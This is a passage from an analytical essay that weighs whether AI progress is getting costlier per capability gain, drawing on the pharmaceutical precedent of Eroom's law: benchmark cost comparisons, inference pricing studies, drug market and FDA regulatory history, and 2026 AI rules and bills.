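With either measure, the cost of a capability gain can rise or fall depending on how the gain is counted. The time horizon doubles three times a year, so if a forecaster counts doublings instead of hours, the cost of each one rises from $137 billion to $242 billion, again an increase of 77%. The ECI can likewise be converted so that the cost falls. For their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7. Fifteen points then amount to a 3.3-million-fold improvement, and capability per dollar rises about 1.8-million-fold in a year.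 They do not claim that models have become millions of times more capable. They note that such magnitudes depend on how capability is defined, but that the condition they test for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on the definition.

Drug approvals do not have this problem because they can be counted. Two approvals are twice as many as one, even if the drugs differ in value. Capability has no such natural unit. Doubling every ECI score, or adding 100 to each, would leave the 77% unchanged, but stretching the top of the scale relative to the bottom would change it, and there is no agreed way to decide which spacing is right. Hours are a real unit of time, but a 64-hour task doesn't necessarily take eight times as much capability as an eight-hour one.

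*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the spacing between models on a capability scale can be sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Zhu built a scale from 4,605 benchmark scores, using ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but in one version of the analysis it cut the estimated fall in the price of a given capability from 59% a year to 32%. Cost per point depends on the size of the gaps between models, which can change even when the ranking doesn't.

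The ECI's spacing also makes a rising cost per point likely. Cunningham and colleagues find that, across models, the index rises about 6.5 points each time training computation grows 2.7-fold, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. Without better algorithms, each further point therefore takes the same percentage increase in computation, and so a larger absolute increase than the last. This mostly restates the scaling laws, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence that AI research is in trouble.

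Whether a forecaster measures capability in points or hours, progress stayed near its trend while these four firms planned to raise capital spending by 77%. Spending can't keep growing at that pace indefinitely, so its growth is more useful to the argument from precedent than whether the cost per capability gain rose or fell. The growth in spending doesn't show how much progress would slow if spending stopped growing, because better algorithms also contributed to the gains.

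Algorithmic efficiency comes closer to having a natural unit, because it measures how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it triples each year, though other estimates run as high as tenfold, and they assume that research effort has also roughly tripled. On those figures, a 1% increase in effort has accompanied about a 1% increase in efficiency.

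Even this result can look like stability or decline, depending on the measure. The ratio of efficiency to research effort is constant. But Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage improvement per unit of effort, which falls by two-thirds a year because each tripling of efficiency takes three times the effort of the last. Cunningham and colleagues treat their inputs as rough, since developers do not publish how they divide research budgets between people, experiments and running AI models.

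### Using a developer's own research spending

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale to compare the company's spending in the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose 4.9-fold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion. These figures are partly the outlet's estimates, because Anthropic runs all its work on shared computing and does not disclose how it allocates the cost between uses. Anthropic's total research and development costs also rose about fivefold.

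If the frontier kept advancing at 15 ECI points a year, the cost per point rose almost fivefold on Anthropic's figures, compared with 77% on the capital spending figures. Time horizon per dollar still improved, but only narrowly. The horizon grew eightfold for 4.9 times the money, which is 1.6 times as much horizon per dollar, down from 4.5 times on the capital spending figures. The improvement would disappear if the horizon doubled every 5.2 months instead of every four. If it doubled every seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, horizon per dollar would fall by a third.

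The table compares each input with the same two outputs. The comparison is approximate because the growth rates come from somewhat different years.

| Input | Growth per year | Cost per ECI point | Cost per hour of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms' capital spending | 1.8-fold | Up 77% | Down 78% |
| Staff at leading developers | 2- to 3-fold | Up 2- to 3-fold | Down 63–75% |
| Final training run | 3.6-fold | Up 3.6-fold | Down 55% |
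| Anthropic's research computing | 4.9-fold | Up 4.9-fold | Down 38% |

Anthropic may not be typical, because its revenue grew about 14-fold over the same period, and a company growing that fast can raise its research budget faster than the industry as a whole. The comparison is also between one company's spending and progress across the whole frontier, to which its rivals contributed. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so comparable figures for it may not be available for some time.

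Research looks far more productive in the same prospectus if its output is measured by revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while computing and infrastructure costs rose 300%. Revenue per dollar of these costs therefore rose about 3.7-fold. But Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so its sales depended partly on how much capacity it had bought a year or more earlier.

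Anthropic's losses are an even worse guide to the cost of research. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because the company's valuation had gone up. Its operating loss was $693 million.

### How the MMLU comparison goes wrong

The MMLU figures in *Humanity in the Age of AI* are the closest equivalent in the AI literature to Scannell's chart. Taken at face value, they show the cost per MMLU point rising from $3.2 billion at the start ($52 billion for 16.1 points) to $69 billion in 2025 ($250 billion for 3.6 points). The drug industry took about four decades to reach a 21-fold increase like this one, which took about four years.

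The increase combines a 4.8-fold rise in spending with a 4.5-fold fall in the yearly gain. The fall in the yearly gain comes largely from the exam's maximum score of 100%. If one model raises the best score from 50% to 66.1% and a later one raises it from 88% to 91.6%, the first gains 16.1 points and the second only 3.6. But the first cuts the number of wrong answers by 32% and the second by 30%. If output were measured as the percentage reduction in errors, there would be hardly any slowdown, and the increase would come almost entirely from the 4.8-fold rise in spending.

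The paper labels its spending figures research and development expenditure but credits them to PitchBook and CB Insights, firms best known for tracking investment in private companies. The figures probably include money that investors put into many kinds of AI businesses, much of it unrelated to improving the best language model. The sources also change from year to year, and the 2025 figure is a projection.

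The chart is presented as proof of diminishing returns, and therefore as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Frontier cost may well be rising, as the ECI calculation suggests, but this chart would show a steep decline in efficiency for any benchmark that models had nearly mastered.

### What it costs to run the models

Prices for using AI models are much easier to find than research budgets, because developers publish them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines archived prices with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and generate, and developers charge by the token. Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for models that have a low price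 per token but produce very long answers.

They then estimated how fast that cost fell for a given score between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and 12-fold on the mathematics. The estimate for software was also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a rise of nearly 50% to a 32-fold fall. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and estimating those of competition between developers, they concluded that better algorithms cut the cost roughly threefold each year.

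Epoch AI's estimates are mostly higher. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold a year. That figure matches a study by Emberson and Roodman. According to Zhu, the study tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, allowing for different models and amounts of reasoning.

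Zhu's own figure is much lower, with the price per token at constant capability falling about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Most of the gap is probably because Zhu estimates the relationship between price and capability across the models on sale, while the others follow the cheapest model at each capability level. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate depends on the level, with prices falling 31-fold a year for models with the highest science scores and 1.7-fold for those with the lowest.

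Almost none of the fall that Zhu measured came from price cuts on existing models. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year, but capability became cheaper because developers kept releasing better models at similar prices. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, and none came between January and July 2026. Seven months without a fall do not show that the trend has ended, but they are a reason not to assume a steady yearly rate.

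A price per completed task would be more useful than a price per token, since customers want finished work. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per task because the data could not support it. The three versions of the new calculation differ on whether the price rose or fell, and every confidence interval is consistent with no change. The main difficulty is that the token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they cannot be used to confirm or contradict the 13-fold figure.

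Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each of their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while token prices fall. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one. The evidence for the rise in running costs is thin, because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record in their data.

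They also estimated how much of the progress depended on this extra spending. When they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, scores on the science questions improved at only about half the usual rate. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. Higher running costs affect customers and also make each experiment more expensive, because developers run their models many times in training and testing.

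A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that frontier models have become more expensive to run because they now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. The models complete tasks at the limit of their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and this share has not increased as models have improved.

This is a good reply to the worry that AI labour will soon cost more than human labour. But it cannot explain the increase that Gundlach and colleagues found, because each of their benchmarks kept the same questions, so the problems did not get harder. Developers got higher scores partly by using larger models and having them reason for longer.

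## First test: do past successes devalue or use up what remains?

The better-than-the-Beatles problem is that once patients have a good, cheap drug, the next one is worth less to them. According to the low-hanging-fruit claim, the next drug takes more work to find because researchers made the easy discoveries first. People often confuse the two because both would mean fewer new drugs per dollar, but they have different implications for AI. Developers will run short of revenue if further gains are worth less. If the gains are instead harder to reach, each one will take more computing and more researchers, however much customers are willing to pay.

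### A new ulcer drug

Drugs that block stomach acid were among the best-selling drugs of the 1980s and 1990s. The best known, omeprazole (Prilosec), is now a cheap generic. Suppose chemists discover a new acid blocker that heals 95% of ulcers within a month.

If no other treatment existed and 40% of ulcers healed on a placebo, a trial with about ten patients in each group would usually be enough to show that the new drug worked, although the regulator would want many more to check its safety. If a generic already healed 90% of ulcers, showing that the new drug was better would take about 430 patients in each group. The second trial would be about forty times as large, even though the chemists' job was the same.

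The drug is also worth less. If a course costs $100 and there is no alternative, an insurer pays $10,000 to treat 100 patients, and 55 more of them recover than would have on a placebo, at about $180 per extra recovery. If the generic costs $10, moving those patients to the new drug costs an extra $9,000 and five more of them recover, at $1,800 per extra recovery. Many insurers would refuse to pay that, and a company that expected them to refuse would not start the project.

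Scannell writes that since the 1980s, health systems have increasingly used cheap generics before newer drugs. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. He gives antidepressants as an example, because companies had launched nearly all of them by the early 1990s.

The timing is evidence against generics as the main cause of Eroom's law. Research efficiency fell at a fairly similar rate in each decade from 1950, but most of the growth in generics came late in that period, so cheap generics cannot account for much of the decline in the 1950s and 1960s. However, a good drug can raise the standard for its successors while it is still under patent, so competition from older drugs may have become a problem before generics were common.

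### Why Scannell ranks low-hanging fruit lower

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) give four objections to the low-hanging-fruit claim. People who make it rarely say what the fruit is. They may also underestimate how hard the early discoveries were, because discoveries tend to look easy in hindsight. They overlook the better-than-the-Beatles problem. Finally, the claim can be circular. If the only evidence that the remaining drugs are hard to find is that research has become expensive, that difficulty can't also explain the expense.

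Scannell adds that, besides the many unused drug targets, the number of compounds chemists could make is infinite for practical purposes.

But companies may have good reason to leave a target unused. When the United States began subsidising prescription drugs for older people through Medicare Part D, it enlarged the market for their medicines. *Does consumer demand pull scientifically novel drug innovation?* uses this change to study how companies respond to growing demand. Most of the response went into follow-on drugs, which use approaches that others have already tried. If the untouched targets had been easy opportunities, more of the new money would probably have gone to them.

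Scannell and Bosley have their own version of the low-hanging-fruit claim. They think researchers have used up the diseases for which laboratory and animal tests reliably predict what will work in patients. Good tests led to good drugs, and research then moved to diseases with worse tests. Their account links the two claims, because cheap, effective drugs push companies out of the areas where discovery was easiest.

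### The case that discoveries have become harder

In a 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that research effort in the drug industry rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall over the whole period.

Effort is measured as spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, so rising pay for scientists cannot explain the result. An 11-fold fall over 37 years means halving about every eleven years, a little slower than Eroom's law. But a count of approvals doesn't show whether drugs are harder to find or need larger trials because good treatments already exist.

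Their evidence on computer chips is more useful here. Keeping up the usual doubling in the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A drop in what customers would pay cannot explain this change, because transistor density is a physical quantity and customers wanted better chips throughout. So discoveries can become harder to make even in a field without a better-than-the-Beatles problem.

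Myers and Pauly (2019), in *Endogenous productivity of demand-induced R&D*, apply an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo to drugs. When demand for grain rises, farmers start cultivating poorer land, so the average yield falls even though nobody has become worse at farming. Similarly, a growing market for medicines makes it worthwhile for companies to pursue ideas that cost more to develop.

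The equation N = αR^β models drug research, where N is the number of new drugs approved and R is research spending. The exponent β describes how quickly returns diminish as spending rises, and α how productive research is at a given level of spending. Dividing both sides by R gives approvals per dollar, αR^(β−1). If β were 0.5, for example, a ninefold increase in spending would cut approvals per dollar to a third even if α stayed the same. Any larger fall would have to come from a decline in α.

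To separate the two, Myers and Pauly used population changes that made some drug markets grow faster than others for reasons unrelated to research. In data from 1985 to 2013, they found that β was stable and α fell significantly. Growth in demand could explain between a third and nearly all of the growth in research spending since 1980. They conclude that their findings fit the low-hanging-fruit claim best.

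Their evidence is good on the role of demand but weaker on why α fell. They had no breakdown of private spending by type of drug after 2000, so they predicted it by assuming that companies still responded to demand as they had before. α would also fall if trials grew larger or if companies moved to diseases in which more projects fail. The better-than-the-Beatles problem could cause both changes.

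Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* takes the opposite view, citing a 2025 study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that the average US firm now obtains about 50% more patents per research dollar than in 1977, although the figures vary too much to be sure of an increase. Firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. Yet the average patent's stock market value has fallen. The article concludes that ideas have become harder to sell because markets no longer reward the most innovative firms.

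This pattern resembles the better-than-the-Beatles problem, since invention continues at the old rate but yields less. But it is weak evidence about drugs, because a company patents a compound years before it knows whether the compound works in patients, and most compounds fail. Patents per dollar could therefore stay steady while approvals per dollar collapsed.

### Where drug companies moved their projects

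If good existing drugs push research towards harder diseases, companies should be choosing to work more on those diseases. *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (2011), by Fabio Pammolli, Laura Magazzini and Massimo Riccaboni, follows research on more than 28,000 compounds from 1990 onwards. Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, gives the figures by disease area. The sales column shows the average yearly sales of a branded drug.

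| Disease area | Share of projects, 1990–1999 | Share of projects, 2000–2007 | Success rate | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer and immune system | 21.8% | 29.8% | 1.8% | $105 million |
| Nervous system | 14.5% | 15.6% | 2.9% | $44 million |
| Infections | 18.9% | 18.4% | 3.9% | $82 million |
| Digestion and metabolism | 7.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% | $15 million |
| Heart and circulation | 10.7% | 6.2% | 4.9% | $46 million |

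Companies moved out of heart disease and into cancer, where projects fail much more often. This fits the better-than-the-Beatles problem, since doctors already had good drugs for high blood pressure. But Riccaboni points out that successful cancer drugs have about twice the total sales, so the higher reward may have attracted companies.

Multiplying the success rate by average sales helps to choose between these explanations. Cancer drugs, excluding those for the immune system, have a success rate of 1.29% and average sales of $92 million, so each project could expect about $1.2 million in yearly sales. A heart drug project could expect $2.2 million. Based on past averages, companies were moving towards projects with lower expected sales. That makes sense if they expected a new heart drug to earn much less than the old ones had, as the better-than-the-Beatles problem predicts. They may also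 have expected cancer drug prices to rise, or wanted to avoid the very large trials that heart drugs often need.

The shift between these broad areas explains little of the fall in success rates. If each area's success rate had stayed at its average, the change in the mix of projects would have lowered the overall rate only from about 4.5% to 4.2%. Riccaboni says the success rate would have stayed constant if companies had kept the same mix of projects. If he is right, nearly all of the fall came from moves between narrower classes of drug within the same area.

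He also estimated that projects started between 2000 and 2004 would produce fewer than half as many new drugs a year as those started in the 1990s. Many of those projects would have reached the market in the 2010s, but approvals rose that decade. A later study by Pammolli and colleagues found that companies kept moving into risky, high-reward areas, especially cancer. Yet failure rates fell at every stage of human trials after 2010, although the fall in phase 3 was not significant and rates remained above their 1990s level. So past successes can push researchers into difficult areas, but those areas can become easier. Obesity, for example, was one of the main high-risk areas in Riccaboni's data years before the GLP-1 drugs succeeded.

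### Which claim fits AI

The low-hanging-fruit claim is easier to test in AI than in drug research, because researchers can use scaling laws to predict how much more computation the next gain will take before anyone pays for it. This removes much of the circularity Scannell and Bosley object to, but only for gains from larger models, since nobody has a comparable forecast of how many good ideas for algorithms remain.

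The better-than-the-Beatles problem needs three things to be true of the old products: they must stay good, become nearly free and satisfy the need.

Old models mostly stay useful because their parameters do not wear out, although their knowledge becomes dated and developers can withdraw them from sale. No one can withdraw an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters and any company with suitable hardware can run it. In this respect, open-weight models are more durable than many antibiotics, which lose their effect as bacteria become resistant.

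The price of a fixed AI capability also falls much faster than the price of a drug. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, but Riccaboni found that the average time from patent to launch rose from 9.7 years in the 1990s to 13.9 years from 2000. That leaves about six years of protected sales, plus any extension, before generics cut the price to around a tenth. If the price of a fixed AI capability falls 13-fold a year, it reaches a tenth of its starting level in eleven months. At Zhu's much slower rate of 40% a year, it takes only four and a half years.

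Open-weight models are the closest thing AI has to generics, and the best of them generally trail the best closed models by months. Unlike a generic, which contains the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, an open-weight model is a different product that may have similar benchmark scores but do worse in actual use. This difference gives the closed model some protection, but for much less than six years.

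### Do old models satisfy the need?

Some uses of AI are like an ulcer that has healed and needs no further treatment. Once a model can transcribe a clear recording or sort customer emails about as well as a careful person, a better model adds little, and a buyer can reasonably choose the cheapest model that works.

A small gain in accuracy that would hardly matter for a single question makes a large difference on a long task, because errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 36% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 97.5% raises completion to about 60%.

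The amount a model saves also affects whether a small improvement is worth buying. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks worth $100 each. A frontier model costs $3 per task, based on Redwood Research's figure of roughly 3% of the human cost, and completes 95 of them. An older model costs 30 cents per task and completes 90. The frontier model costs an extra $270 and completes another $500 worth of work. Unlike the insurer with a cheap ulcer drug, the firm should pay for the better product, unless the difference falls below about three tasks in a hundred.

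The evidence suggests that customers still want the better product. If most had been content with the old models, developers would probably have cut prices to keep them from moving to cheaper rivals, but Zhu found few such cuts. This evidence is only suggestive, because a developer can also compete on price by releasing a small, cheap model under a new name.

Anthropic's accounts are more direct evidence. In a market for generics, competition pushes prices down towards costs. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its computing costs, while open-weight models were available and last year's capabilities were getting cheaper.

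Anthropic may have taken some of those sales from rivals, in which case its growth overstates the growth in demand for frontier models as a whole. Its shortage of computing capacity may also have kept prices up. The evidence will be better once developers have enough capacity to compete for every customer. For now, AI meets the conditions on durability and price, but it satisfies the need only in some uses.

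### How far the two fields differ

A better general model can do work that earlier models could not, so the AI market can grow even as demand from existing uses is met. A new acid blocker, by contrast, treats the same illness as the old one. Drug companies can turn to unmet needs instead, but each new disease usually requires its own research programme, whereas one improvement in a general model can help with law, software and accounting at once.

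This advantage could shrink. Software and mathematics suit AI training unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers. If cheap models met the demand for this work, developers would have to make money from tasks whose results are harder to judge, much as drug companies moved from infections to Alzheimer's disease. The remaining market might be very large but expensive to reach.

AI also differs from drug research in that an old model can do some of the work of building the next one, such as writing code or generating training data. Drug research builds on itself more weakly because an old drug cannot do research, but like AI it gains useful knowledge from past work. Riccaboni found that later patents cite the patents of drugs that failed in trials almost as often as those of successful drugs, so researchers evidently learn from failures. Doctors also discover new uses for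 approved drugs by watching their effects in patients.

Developers don't keep all the benefit of this. A competitor can train its own model on a frontier model's answers, which makes the next advance cheaper for the whole field but gives the leader less time to profit from the last one.

### Revenue would suffer before capability

A short lead makes it hard to recover the cost of research. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a new model and has six months before cheaper rivals match it. To recover its money in that time, it must earn profits at a rate of $10 billion a year before research costs. If the next model costs 2.5 times as much and the lead is still six months, the required rate is $25 billion a year. A drug that costs $2.67 billion to bring to market and has six years of protection needs to earn only about $445 million a year. These calculations overstate the profits AI developers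 need during the lead, because some customers will stay after rivals catch up, but they show how much depends on the next model finding new buyers.

If it didn't find them, the developer's revenue would suffer first. A cheaper model that is nearly as good does not lower another model's Epoch Capabilities Index score or time horizon. Capability would keep rising as long as investors covered the shortfall and the developer had computing power it had already bought. Progress would slow only when weak revenue began to limit the research budget, so a forecaster who watched only capability would see the problem late.

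An earlier sign would be customers moving their spending to open-weight or older models even though frontier models were still clearly better. Frontier developers would then have to cut their prices towards those of the cheaper models or accept lower sales. Slower revenue growth alone would be ambiguous, since a shortage of computing power, a recession or one company losing customers to rivals could also cause it. The slowdown would be much stronger evidence if it affected several leading developers at once, while they had spare capacity and their models were still improving.

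Research spending as a share of sales has risen in the drug industry but fallen steeply at Anthropic, where revenue has grown much faster than research costs.

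## Second test: does regulation raise the cost of each gain?

The cautious-regulator problem is that an accident leads to a new requirement, which then stays in place for decades. Regulators have reason to be cautious, since the public blames them for a harmful drug they approved but rarely for a patient who died waiting for a good one. Scannell and his co-authors give the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, as an example of a requirement that may no longer be useful. They think it probably adds little to safety but still eliminates some drug candidates.

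This part of the drug precedent applies to AI only if regulation caused much of Eroom's law and AI developers face, or will soon face, similarly expensive rules.

### How proof of efficacy became law

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. They did not have to show that it worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object before a deadline.

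Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 on new drugs that critics considered overpriced and often useless. A drug company's former medical director testified that firms sold many of their failures. But Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required proof that a drug works, gave the FDA control over human trials and ended automatic approval.

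The requirement for proof of efficacy had little to do with the thalidomide accident. The drug worked as a sedative, but it wasn't safe. The accident created support for a measure that Kefauver already wanted. The AI bills already in Congress are therefore worth knowing about, because an AI accident could help pass one that would not have prevented the accident.

### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman counted an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a statistical model using data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law. He then weighed the value of the missing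 drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones, and estimated a net cost equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's model covers demand for drugs but leaves out the difficulty of finding them. If good ideas had become scarcer, or if better toxicology had made safety testing more expensive, his method would attribute the result to the law. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His model explains that drop by market conditions, but the fall still shows how much the number could change without a new law.

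Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies had access to the same science, and thalidomide had shaken British doctors more directly than American ones. But Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and launched at home per inflation-adjusted research dollar, with 1960–61 set to 100.

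| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 100 | 100 |
| 1962–66 | 23 | 57 |
| 1966–70 | 17 | 35 |
| 1970–74 | 13 | 15 |

By 1966–70, research efficiency had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause of the US fall except the US law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More detailed estimates put the increase at between 1.8-fold and 2.3-fold, which was more than a third of the total rise in cost. One of these estimates measures the strictness of regulation by the FDA's approval time, which rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

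The comparison is designed to underestimate the effect of the US law. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to meet American rules too. Both would have reduced British efficiency and made the US law look less costly than it was. But the British baseline uses only two years of data, and the method counts any other difference between the two countries after 1962 as an effect of the law.

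The figures for 1970–74 are harder to explain. By then efficiency had fallen eightfold in the United States and nearly sevenfold in Britain, so most of the gap had closed. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's stricter law of 1971 caused the late decline there. But companies had started work on most of those drugs well before 1971, so the new law could only have delayed or stopped them at a late stage. Or both countries may have had the same underlying problem, which began earlier in the United States.

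An earlier study by the economist Martin Baily tried to separate the effect of regulation from the exhaustion of good research opportunities, and found that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of regulation remained but the evidence for exhaustion disappeared. This counts only modestly against the low-hanging-fruit claim, because Baily measured exhaustion simply by the number of recent new drugs.

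### One step in a long decline

An 80-fold fall in efficiency is a little more than six halvings. If the 1962 law raised the cost of a new drug 2.3-fold, it accounts for just over one of those halvings and leaves a 35-fold fall to explain. Regulation could explain the whole decline only if there had been between five and eight changes as large as the 1962 law.

The timing also suggests causes other than regulation. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that US efficiency was already falling by about 10% a year before 1960, though the estimate is imprecise. In Britain it fell by about 15% a year during the 1960s, before companies there had to prove efficacy. A single law should cause a sharp drop and then a return to the earlier trend, but the 2012 series shows a steady decline.

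Many small requirements could still add up to a steady decline. The FDA might ask for one more safety study after each bad side effect, without any new law. This explanation is plausible for the earlier decades but weaker for the later ones, because there is evidence that trial costs have been flat since 2000.

### When regulators relax

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers, who worked to deadlines. Approvals jumped in the mid-1990s as the agency cleared its backlog, then fell back.

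Suppose companies submit 25 good drugs a year and each review takes 30 months. About 62 drugs are then under review at any time. If the agency cuts the review to 12 months, that number falls to 25, and the agency approves an extra 37 drugs during the changeover. After that, approvals return to 25 a year. Patients get every later drug 18 months sooner, and companies get more years of protected sales, but research still costs about as much per drug.

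The 2012 paper attributes part of the same jump to HIV drugs. The FDA approved the first of these, AZT, in 1987 after researchers stopped a placebo trial early because far more patients were dying on the placebo. From 1992 it let companies win approval for drugs against serious diseases with early evidence, such as a laboratory measurement likely to predict benefit, and confirm the benefit later. Regulators can relax their requirements when people are visibly dying for lack of a drug. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, credits the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits.

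The same paper finds that making it easier to sell generics lowers prices and leaves consumers better off overall, but discourages new drugs. So looser regulation doesn't always raise research efficiency, because it can also strengthen the cheap competition behind the better-than-the-Beatles problem.

The FDA has loosened several rules since the start of 2025. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out some animal tests for antibody drugs, and in June it announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs from about a year to one or two months. In early 2026 its leaders said that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two.

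The change in the number of trials could save the most money. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, dropping one phase 3 trial would cut direct spending on a successful drug by about a fifth. The average saving will be smaller because the FDA already approved many drugs based on a single trial. It is too early to see any effect on approvals per dollar.

### The case for strict rules

Peltzman left drug safety out of his calculation, so the net cost he found does not include the value of preventing another thalidomide. He also judged a drug's worth largely by how demand for it changed after doctors had used it. That works if doctors can tell from experience whether a drug helps, but they often can't. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor who gives a drug to 20 patients can't tell how many would have recovered anyway. A controlled trial can measure this, but individual doctors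 can't easily run one.

Peltzman's strongest point is that the law doesn't seem to have removed mainly bad drugs. Expert ratings he collected suggest that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. But if a rule did keep useless drugs off the market, approvals per dollar would fall even as patients became better off. AI capability measures have the same limitation. A safety rule that lowers scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by a few points may be well worth having, even though it makes progress look slower.

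### The rules AI developers face

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to obtain approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. The EU comes closest to having a regulator with real power over developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, fine developers and order them to withdraw a model, though these powers mostly apply after release.

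California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Baker Botts writes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the state rules that a federal bill might replace cover risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These duties take staff time, but a developer can meet most of them while training its next model.

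Compliance with federal AI policy is voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

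Some rules have already loosened. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, a bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would suspend state AI laws for three years.

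### An FDA for AI?

Several people in Washington have proposed treating AI models like drugs. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a website on law and security policy. Just Security describes the June order as a rejection of that idea, but also as groundwork for it. The order directs agencies to develop a test for when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous, which a mandatory vetting system would need.

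Developers worry that voluntary reviews will gradually become compulsory, which the AI news site VKTR (2026) calls "approval creep". A bill introduced in November, the American AI Security Act, would make the change in one step. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release, the same kind of safeguard that US drug law had before 1962.

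Other bills differ mainly in who has to prove what. Anthropic's draft bill would require safety tests and outside evaluators, but Baker Botts notes that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that one of three specified dangers would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under drug law, the company has to prove its case before it can sell the product. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state laws while letting the government block unsafe models, so it would tighten some rules and remove others.

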